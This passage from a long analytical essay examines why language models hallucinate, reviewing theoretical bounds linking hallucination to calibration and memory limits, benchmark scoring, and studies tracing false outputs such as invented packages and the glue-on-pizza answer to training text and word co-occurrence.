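hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

This version of the bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The third term is negligible for statements about what people ate for lunch, because vastly more of the possible statements are false than true. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. That is more than the whole singleton rate in the example, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing about birthdays.

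*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a version of the bound that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know", and it is much stronger here. The corresponding term subtracts only 2/364, or about half a percentage point, from the singleton rate. The bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a training set of N examples. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must give false answers at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, that minimum drops to about 8%.

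Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could prove a much higher bound in general, because a simple program that memorises every fact in the training text already comes close to this one. In the birthday example, the program would write one of the 320 memorised birthdays 80% of the time and a random unseen birthday statement the other 20%. It is nearly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. Nobody would say it has a world model, because it is only a list of facts and a random guesser.

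### Errors that the bound does not explain

*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the conclusion that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the conclusion that its hallucination rate roughly equals the share of missing facts. The first follows whenever that share exceeds the error terms. Neither conclusion covers every kind of falsehood. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate on facts that tend to appear more than once in its training text, or on systematic facts such as sums.

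This argument does not explain why language models became notorious for inventing references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a real article usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes, and the singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack capacity, since their weights have to hold a great deal besides article titles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that the models represent references poorly, and remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. They contrast references with country capitals, which appear many times in the training text and which models rarely get wrong.

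The bound fits one of Marcus's two best examples better than the other. Harry Shearer's nationality surely appears many times in the training text, so the bound doesn't explain why a model would get it wrong. The bound comes closer to covering the pet chicken Henrietta, because hardly any text records which people keep chickens. Missing information therefore doesn't explain every hallucination, and it would be a mistake to treat Henrietta as the typical case.

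Even for arbitrary facts, the theorem applies only to calibrated models. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Experiments largely confirm the relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination, as a later section describes.

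### Producing truths and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives the result about missing facts from a more general link between producing valid statements and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then, for any base model,

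err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model makes an error when it writes, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with the model's own writing. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. In a calibrated model, the rejected statements must have the right total probability. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and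 errors make up the rest.

The bound can be nearly exact, as with the birthday of one person missing from the training text. Suppose the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

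A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model would have a large δ, since it would put all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text. When δ is large, some simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the training text better. Ordinary training tends to make such improvements and so keep δ small, which is why the result concerns base models. The argument does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, or on the kind of neural network used today.

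Models get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern that could be learned. A model can also fail the test because it cannot represent a pattern that exists, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a poor model. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", it must give the same probabilities for both sentences, because both openings end in "out of". If it gives "her mind" probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q for the first sentence and q for the second, so its average error rate is one half for any q, however much text it is trained on.

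Letter counting is a modern example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers as high as 7. The models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

An error like this is better evidence in the dispute than a wrong birthday, because the right answer follows from a rule and a model with the right representation would get it. The error shows that DeepSeek-V3 was not using a reliable representation of the spelling. But "poor model" is a broader diagnosis than that. Kalai and colleagues also apply it to invented references, where it could mean either that the model has an incomplete representation of the literature or that it represents only how references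 usually look.

### Why assistants keep guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the tests developers care about discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit. OpenAI's summary of the paper adds that the tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

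The proposed remedy is to tell the model how much a mistake costs. If the instructions set a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and guessing a birthday becomes a very bad bet.

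Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring changes the measured benefit of a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. With one point deducted for each mistake, the method raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

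I don't think this is the whole explanation, because developers can penalise false answers during post-training regardless of what public benchmarks reward. But it is another reason why the number of hallucinations is a poor measure of what an assistant represents.

### A blurry copy of the web

Invented references suggest that a model can also be wrong about facts that its training text repeats. The best-known explanation is in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. It begins with a German construction company that copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine in 2013. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The machine compressed its scan of each page before printing it. To save space, it stored one copy of regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels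 as the same. The computer scientist David Kriesel, who investigated, also found a scan in which many 6s had turned into 8s, according to *A New Source of Data Errors* (2014).

These numbers were wrong but sharp, so readers had less reason to doubt them than if they had been blurred. Chiang argues that hallucinations are the same kind of error. In his analogy, the text of the web is compressed to a hundredth of its size by keeping its statistical regularities and discarding the exact words. A program that rebuilds text from this file fills the gaps with grammatical sentences, so readers can't tell where the gaps were without checking the original.

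The copier is an odd case for the four accounts of error because it used lookup as well as compression. It stored small images and returned them, and the error arose because it had stored one image in place of three. So a system can keep literal copies, return only those copies, and still produce a false statement that was not in the original.

Chiang also gives a reason why compression might lead to understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could also do any other sum. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia without loss, partly because he believes that the greatest compression requires understanding the text.

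Chiang doubted that language models had got this far. GPT-3 was nearly always right when adding or subtracting two-digit numbers but only 10% of the time with five digits, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1. This was good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general procedure for addition, though it is weak evidence about today's models, which can write out their working. Chiang's more lasting point is that we associate paraphrase with students who have understood the material, so a system that lost the exact words might impress us more than one that kept them.

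### The best use of a limited memory

Compression explains why a model makes errors, but not why a model without room to store every fact would state falsehoods confidently instead of forgetting facts or expressing doubt. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a theorem about this. They treat factual knowledge as membership testing, which means deciding whether an item belongs to a set. The items are all the plausible statements of some kind, and the set contains the facts the model has learned. The model assigns each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is one of those facts.

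The paper makes the task easier than real life by counting every statement outside its set of facts as false. A model with enough capacity could then be perfect just by memorising the set, so missing information cannot cause any errors. The paper also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and make up a tiny share of the plausible statements.

The model loses −ln x when it gives a fact confidence x, and −ln(1 − x) when it gives a falsehood confidence x. Guo and Li show that the best possible memory of a given size does three things. It gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives exactly that confidence to a fraction q of the falsehoods as well, and it gives all other falsehoods a confidence of zero. The room it needs is

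log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

A simple memory device shows where this formula comes from. Instead of storing each fact in full, it stores a ten-bit code for the fact, in a slot whose position is computed from the statement. To check a statement, the device computes its slot and code, and accepts the statement if the code matches the one stored there. Every fact passes, but a false statement also passes by chance once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, and the device can't distinguish it from a fact because it stores only the codes. Forgetting some facts entirely would be worse under this scoring, since a fact with zero confidence incurs an infinite loss.

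Suppose there are a million facts among a trillion plausible statements. With ten bits per fact, the memory accepts nearly a billion falsehoods, or almost a thousand for every fact. Each further bit per fact halves that number, so about 20 bits per fact would reduce it to one falsehood per fact. How often a user would notice the falsehoods depends on how the memory is used. If someone asked about random false statements, the memory would wrongly accept only one in 1,024. But if a program picked statements uniformly at random from all those the memory accepts, 99.9% of them would be false.

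A stricter confidence threshold does not help with this optimal memory, because any threshold high enough to reject one of the accepted falsehoods would also reject every fact. Guo and Li prove a related result for memories that only answer yes or no and may forget some facts. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, such a memory can avoid accepting any falsehoods only if it has unlimited storage or rejects everything. A model can get around this limit by searching documents, which provide storage outside its weights.

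Guo and Li tested this on real networks by training small ones to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theorem predicts, the networks gave some strings outside the set the same high confidence as those inside it. The network with one parameter per fact used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It needed 14–22% more information than the minimum in both cases. Pretraining made fine-tuning faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between information and errors, presumably because knowledge about books helps little with arbitrary numbers.

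Limited capacity is a less clear explanation for the errors of very large models. Guo and Li's small networks stored close to two bits per parameter. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, with about 600 billion parameters, could store 1.2 trillion bits, enough for 60 billion facts at 20 bits each. References take more bits than that, but well-known ones should still fit. Guo and Li answer that the capacity a model uses for arbitrary facts can be far smaller than its total capacity, because language and reasoning also take up capacity and improve its predictions more. If so, a model might get references wrong partly because it has used its capacity for more general knowledge. This is a better version of Mishra's argument that abstraction leads to hallucination.

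### Saying something new

Under both results about limited information, a model could still avoid errors by repeating its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model would never err if it only reproduced passages from an error-free text, though it would be bad at predicting new text. Research on language generation in the limit covers the case where a learner must produce something new.

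*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes the basic model, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this model, a "language" is an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a collection that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, so that each string eventually appears. At each step, the learner must produce a string that the opponent has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, every string it produces belongs to the chosen language.

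For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers and the possible languages are the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. The opponent shows 24 and 36. A cautious learner can offer 48 and 60, because every language in the collection that contains 24 and 36 also contains all the multiples of 12. If the language is the multiples of 6, this learner makes no mistakes, but it can't yet offer 18 or 30. A bolder learner might try 18, which is right if the language is the multiples of 6 but wrong if it is the multiples of 4 or 12.

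Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable collection). This was surprising because Dana Angluin had shown in the 1980s that a learner often cannot work out which language the opponent chose. A learner can therefore keep producing new, valid strings forever without identifying the rule behind them. This is a reason not to treat a run of correct answers as proof that a model has found the right underlying structure.

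However, their method could end up producing only a vanishingly small part of the language. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the learner must also cover the language well, a requirement called breadth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarises this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

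Whether breadth requires endless error depends on how much breadth one demands. Panigrahi and colleagues report that, for every countable collection of languages, a later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half the language in the long run while making only finitely many errors. No method can guarantee more than half, because the learner isn't allowed to repeat what the opponent has shown, and the opponent could have shown the other half.

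Panigrahi and colleagues then let the learner keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. They find uncountable collections of languages for which endless errors are necessary. For any rate above zero and up to 100%, there is a collection for which a learner can get its error rate down to that level but no lower. For one collection, the opponent can stop any given learner from ever producing a correct string. For another, a learner can stop making errors after a finite time if it covers only a negligible share of the language, and it couldn't guarantee covering more however much it hallucinated.

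These results are further from real chatbots than the others, because the opponent can be as unhelpful as possible, the learner has unlimited time, and the strings have no meaning. They support the idea that going beyond the examples leads to some falsehoods. But producing new strings is a very weak kind of generalisation, and the word-pair model does it too.

### What a world model could change

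The theorems rule out perfect lookup for a model that predicts text well. A system that returned only true stored facts would give no probability to the new facts that keep appearing in real text, so it could not be calibrated. If it also had too little storage, it could not reliably recognise even the facts it had learned. The theorems still allow imperfect lookup. Kalai and Vempala's list with a random guesser satisfies their bound, and a table of short codes comes close to the best memory that Guo and Li's theorem allows.

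These proofs do not depend on whether the learner has a world model. Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal "super-intelligent" model to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. A calibrated model is therefore about as likely to give a wrong birthday if it has an incomplete world model as if it repeats and recombines text, so wrong birthdays are little evidence for either explanation, even if we count more of them.

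A world model could reduce hallucinations about facts that are only partly arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. They point out that this assumption fails if many people have predictable eating habits, since a model could learn the habits and hallucinate less often about lunches. Similarly, a model that represented where people grew up could make good guesses about their native languages even if no text stated them. Errors about such facts, like the one about Shearer's nationality, are therefore the ones worth studying.

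Kalai and Vempala end with a related puzzle. Perhaps nobody has written down that 17 < 124,398, just as nobody has written down the title of a book that doesn't exist. People know that it is acceptable to make up the inequality, as long as it is correct, but not the title. Kalai and Vempala think language models may be able to represent this difference too. A model that did so and acted on it could state new truths of arithmetic and decline to invent book titles. The theorems don't rule out such a model, but it would have to give up calibration.

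## Tracing false statements back to the training text

The simplest versions of the theorems assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text is full of jokes, superstitions, conspiracy theories and misprints, so a model may state a falsehood just because someone wrote it. Such an error is little evidence for or against a world model, since a person who understands the world well will also repeat a mistake from a trusted book. Researchers estimate how common these errors are by searching the training text for false statements that models have made.

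### Three types of error

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models on nine tasks, broke each answer into separate claims and checked the claims automatically. They then searched large collections of text for some of the false ones and sorted these into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text, but the model still got it wrong.
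- Type B: the false claim was in the training text, or the text contained something that is false when taken out of context.
- Type C: the text contained neither.

A single error can come from both an incomplete world model and the repetition or recombination of text. For example, if a model says that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, its training text probably contained both accurate news reports and conspiracy websites.

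The results depended heavily on the subject. One task was to write Python programs, which often rely on packages, ready-made code that programmers download by name. Models sometimes name packages that do not exist. Depending on the model, between 38% and 72% of the distinct invented names appeared in the text that Ravichander and colleagues searched.

Another task used questions about meetings that could not have happened, such as "the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt". Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. OLMo, a small open model, answered as if the meeting had happened in 84% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 3 of about 1,500. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and looked for documents that mentioned both people, but rarely found any. This was a very loose test for Type B, since a document can mention two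 people without describing a meeting between them. Finding so few matches is therefore strong evidence that the models did not copy these stories. It does not rule out recombination, because the question already includes the claim that the meeting was famous, and a model that has only learned how people write about famous meetings could supply a place, a date and a topic of conversation.

In a third task, models had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The right answer was always no, but models often said yes and named someone. For the Llama models, the training text usually contained a Wikipedia article giving that senator's real education, which makes these errors Type A. Missing information can't explain most of them. But the wrong college came from the question, and the model only had to name a senator to go with it, not say where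 that senator studied. The model may have represented the senator's education correctly and not used it, or may never have learned it from the article.

### Invented packages that were not invented

The package result is the only one of the three that suggests widespread copying, and it is weaker than it looks.

| Model | Text searched | Invented names found |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
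| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The counts are small. Even if the 29 names from Llama-3-70B were a random sample, finding 21 of them would fit a true share between about 54% and 85%. Only OLMo's developers had published their training text, a collection called Dolma, so for the other models Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web pages that may overlap with the real training text. A name missing from C4 could still be elsewhere in Llama's data, so the true shares could be higher. OLMo, whose actual training text they could search, has the lowest share.

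Some of the names, such as "my_class", "your_module" and "yourapp", are placeholders that programmers replace with names of their own. They would turn up in almost any large collection of code. A model that writes one is probably following the same custom, not claiming that such a package exists.

Other names on the list are real. Ravichander and colleagues took each name from the line where the program imports it and looked it up in the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue, and in Python's own documentation. But programs import modules, and a module's name can differ from the name of its package. For example, a popular tool for building web services is listed in the index as "djangorestframework", but programs import it as "rest_framework", which is on the list of hallucinations for two Llama models. Their method therefore counted correct code as a hallucination and, because correct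 code is common in the training text, as a falsehood the model had learned there. The researchers found this problem themselves when they read some of the matching documents. They also found names of local files, outdated packages, parts of other packages, and code in other programming languages.

The search also needed a comparison with correct output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights stretches of OLMo's output that appear word for word in the model's training text. In one example, the tool matched a step in a calculation that correctly gives the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 as 210. Since correct statements also have matches, a match for a false one does not show that the model copied it. It would help to know whether false names match more often than equally plausible names that no model produced.

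In a much larger study, *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the confusion between modules and packages. They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models, took package names from any installation commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not in the official indexes for Python or JavaScript, including 205,474 distinct made-up names.

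Spracklen and colleagues did not search any training text, but they tested two ways it could have supplied the invented package names. A model might have read about a package before it was deleted, but deleted packages accounted for only 0.17% of the invented Python names. A model might also have confused Python with another language, and 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Some of those matches are probably coincidences, since the JavaScript index has more than five million entries.

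The study's other results also suggest that models make up most of these names. Of the distinct names, 81% were each produced by just one model, even though the study included several models from the same families, which had presumably learned from much the same text. Names copied from that text should have turned up in more than one model. But the figure counts a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared hundreds of times, and the most common invented names were more often shared between models.

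Spracklen and colleagues also repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. A name that always comes back may have been memorised, but a model will also repeat a guess every time if it assigns that guess a much higher probability than any alternative. Three of the four models tested could distinguish real packages from invented ones with over 75% accuracy, even when they had invented the names themselves. This is some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised a false name as a real package would probably classify it as real.

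Nearly half of the invented names differed from the closest real name by at least six added, removed or changed characters, so they were not mostly misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues take a difference of ten or more to mean that two names probably share no theme, but spelling is a poor measure of shared theme. "django_rest_framework_json_view", which a model invented in the HALoGEN study, is twelve characters longer than "djangorestframework" and obviously about the same thing. It looks like a plausible name for a real package, as both the recombination and the compression accounts would predict.

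More recent studies have the same measurement problems. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7% of their Python packages, or 32.3% if the count mistakenly includes modules that come with Python. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), five newer models used 403 Python modules, of which 47 did not exist. Most of these were one-off mistakes rather than inventions that all the models shared.

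### A microscope that does not exist

Some falsehoods clearly come from the training text. A good example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds technical but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Decades later the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

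Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, they concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but they did not find the exact documents.

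Copying is by far the best explanation for why the models produce "vegetative electron microscopy", because otherwise they would have arrived at the same meaningless phrase by a third accident. But copying doesn't show that the models lack knowledge of microscopes. The prompts came from papers that contain the phrase, so a model that predicts text well should produce it whether or not it represents what a microscope is. A more informative test would be to ask a model how vegetative electron microscopy works and check whether the answer identifies the phrase as meaningless.

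Common misconceptions are a more important case, because people write them down far more often. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people would answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis (it doesn't). They expected models to produce "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in human text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which makes sense if the errors are imitations, since a larger model imitates better. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception.

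Lin and her colleagues chose many of the questions after seeing GPT-3 fail similar ones, so the 58% does not estimate how often GPT-3 was truthful in general. The pattern with size also did not last. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that post-training improved it greatly. A likely reason is that the training text contained both the misconceptions and their corrections, and that post-training made the model more likely to give the corrections. If so, the earlier errors were not due to gaps in what the model had learned.

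HALoGEN later included the false answers from TruthfulQA in a set of 1,780 false claims and asked models to find scientific references supporting them. GPT-4 offered references for 48% of the claims it was given, and it made up about a third of the titles. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can also learn falsehoods from its own output during post-training.

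### Glue on pizza

Gary Marcus's favourite example of copying, which comes from Google's AI Overviews, is less useful than it seems. Google began showing these summaries, written by a language model, above its search results in the United States in May 2024. When someone searched for why cheese was not sticking to pizza, the overview suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce", according to Digital Trends. The source was an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

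Marcus compared the joke, which suggests mixing in Elmer's glue for a little extra tackiness, with the overview, which suggests adding non-toxic glue for more tackiness. He called the overview's advice partial regurgitation and concluded that the model had no knowledge of glue, food or human taste.

He was right about the paraphrase. But the joke was probably in the model's input when it wrote the answer. Google's blog post about the incident, *AI Overviews*, explains that the feature works differently from a chatbot. It finds web pages that match the search and is meant to show only information that those pages support. Google blamed the glue advice on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". It gave a similar explanation for an overview that recommended eating rocks. A geological software company had republished a satirical article, apparently from the Onion (Fortune, 2024),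 and few other pages discussed the question.

Google had an interest in this explanation, because it let the company say that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate. But later events support it. 9to5Google reported that the overviews recommended glue again, this time using news articles about the original mistake. A model answering only from its weights could hardly have used such recent articles.

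The glue answer is therefore poor evidence about what the weights contain. It was not a hallucination in the summarisation sense, because the source supported it. The model did fail to reject an obvious joke, so it did not use whatever relevant knowledge it may have had. But Google had designed the system to report what web pages say. Testing whether the model knew that glue is not food would have required asking it without the search results.

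### Memorised text

Models can also copy long passages from their weights alone. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a model reproduces more of its training text if it is larger, if the text appears more often in the training data, and if the prompt contains more of the passage. All three relationships are roughly log-linear, so each doubling of a given factor adds about the same amount of reproduced text.

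Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. According to the legal article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model can sometimes produce a nearly exact copy of a work even when nobody can get an exact one from it.

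These results weaken Hinton's argument that models store only weights and so cannot be pasting text together. If a program can rebuild a whole novel from its weights, the weights contain the novel for most practical purposes. Marcus was right to cite the passages in the New York Times lawsuit.

But memorisation of true text does not explain false statements, because an exact copy of a true passage is also true unless the model gives it in answer to the wrong question. Memorisation and hallucination also tend to occur under different conditions. Models memorise text best when it appears many times, but *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that models hallucinated less on average when the prompt's word sequences were more frequent in the training text. Questions in common wording may also be easier for other reasons. Larger models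 memorise more, but in HALoGEN the larger Llama models invented less than the smaller ones on four of the six tasks where a model was supposed to answer.

A model's output can also fall between copying and true generalisation. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026), which studied mainly image generators, found that such outputs became more common as the training set outgrew the model's memory, then rarer as the training set grew further. In older kinds of memory network, these outputs can be blends of stored patterns. Similar blends in a language model would look much like what Marcus describes, but they would be a stage on the way to generalisation rather than a permanent limit.

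### Words that often appear together

A false statement can come from the training text even if no document contains it, as in Marcus's explanation of why a model wrote that Harry Shearer was British. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for errors like this in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how many documents contained the subject of a question together with each possible answer.

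| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer (documents) | Right answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell's birthplace | London (246) | Detroit (19) |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France (3,420) | Belgium (87) |
| Place of Yutaka Abe's death | Tokyo (43) | Kyoto (14) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google (5,167) | Nokia (1,744) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. Kang and Choi also ranked the possible answers to each question by these counts and grouped the errors by where the right answer ranked. The share was 95% in the group where the right answer ranked lowest. Much of that high share follows from how they formed the groups, because almost any wrong answer, even one chosen at random, will rank above a right answer that is near the bottom.

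The group where the right answer came second is more informative because only one word ranked higher there. GPT-J chose that word in 15% of its errors, whereas a model picking wrong answers at random from a long list would almost never choose it. Word association therefore seems to cause some errors, but it doesn't explain the other 62% of the total.

Even the errors that fit could have another cause. London appears in documents about many different people, so GPT-J may have produced it as a typical birthplace, as the compression account predicts, and not because of a link with Tim Mitchell. Researchers can separate these explanations by checking whether the error depends on what the model has learned about the subject, as it does in an associated hallucination.

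Kang and Choi wrote a program that always chose the word that appeared in the most documents with the subject. When they restricted its choices to answers of the right kind, such as cities for a question about a birthplace, it got about 60% of the facts right, as good as GPT-J. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of a world model, because counting how often words appear together can achieve it too.

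Zhang, Li and Wu, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models trained on a small amount of new text are biased towards learning which words appear together, but can also learn factual associations, which they represent differently. Word association can override information in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes work in which models were asked whether one statement follows from another. They sometimes judged this by whether the second statement had appeared in their training text, instead of by what the first statement said.

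### When common facts hide rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict how often association would lead a model to a false answer. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer", so the model answered as if the question were about famous North Koreans.

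They measure this with pairs of facts that share most of their wording. Suppose the training text contains m statements of a common kind for every n statements of a rare kind. The relative hallucination rate, R, is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer to the rare question, and 1 if the words that distinguish the questions don't affect how likely it is to give that answer.

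Zhang and colleagues found that R grows with the logarithm of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀).

P is the relative popularity, m/n. L is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. For "A famous singer in North Korea is", the count is one distinguishing token and six shared ones, so L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. S is the size of the model. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Each formula varies one of P, L and S and holds the other two fixed.

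For example, if R is 0.2 when the common kind is 5 times as frequent and 0.4 when it is 25 times as frequent, the law predicts an R of 0.6 at 125 times. The law must fail at high enough ratios, because R can't keep rising once the model gives the common answer every time.

To find these relationships, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. Nothing in this data contradicted the right answers, so false training text could not have caused the errors. The researchers then used the same law to predict error rates in existing models after further training on artificial facts written in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to answer Dubai even for the event in Istanbul. The predictions differed from the actual rates by an average of 8%, equivalent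 to predicting 54% when the actual rate was 50%.

Associations produced false answers from entirely correct data, as they did in the word-pair model, and here the errors were fairly predictable. But random tokens don't describe anything, so a model that learns them has no world to represent. The experiment therefore can't show that models also rely on associations when they have something better to use. The Dubai test has a similar limitation, because nothing about the events would help anyone work out where they happened.

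There is less evidence from ordinary training text. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo to name someone who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it answered Albert Einstein. In Dolma, OLMo's training corpus, they counted 11,365 mentions for the positive version and 7,265 for the negative one. This example and their four others fit the law, but they don't show how many of OLMo's errors have this cause.

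Larger models were more prone to overshadowing, which is the most surprising part of the law. The larger Llama models, however, produced fewer hallucinations on most of HALoGEN's tasks. Both results can be true because a larger model may learn more facts overall and still be more likely to give the common answer when a rare fact competes with a very similar common one. The overshadowing comparison also mixed several model families, which differed in more than size.

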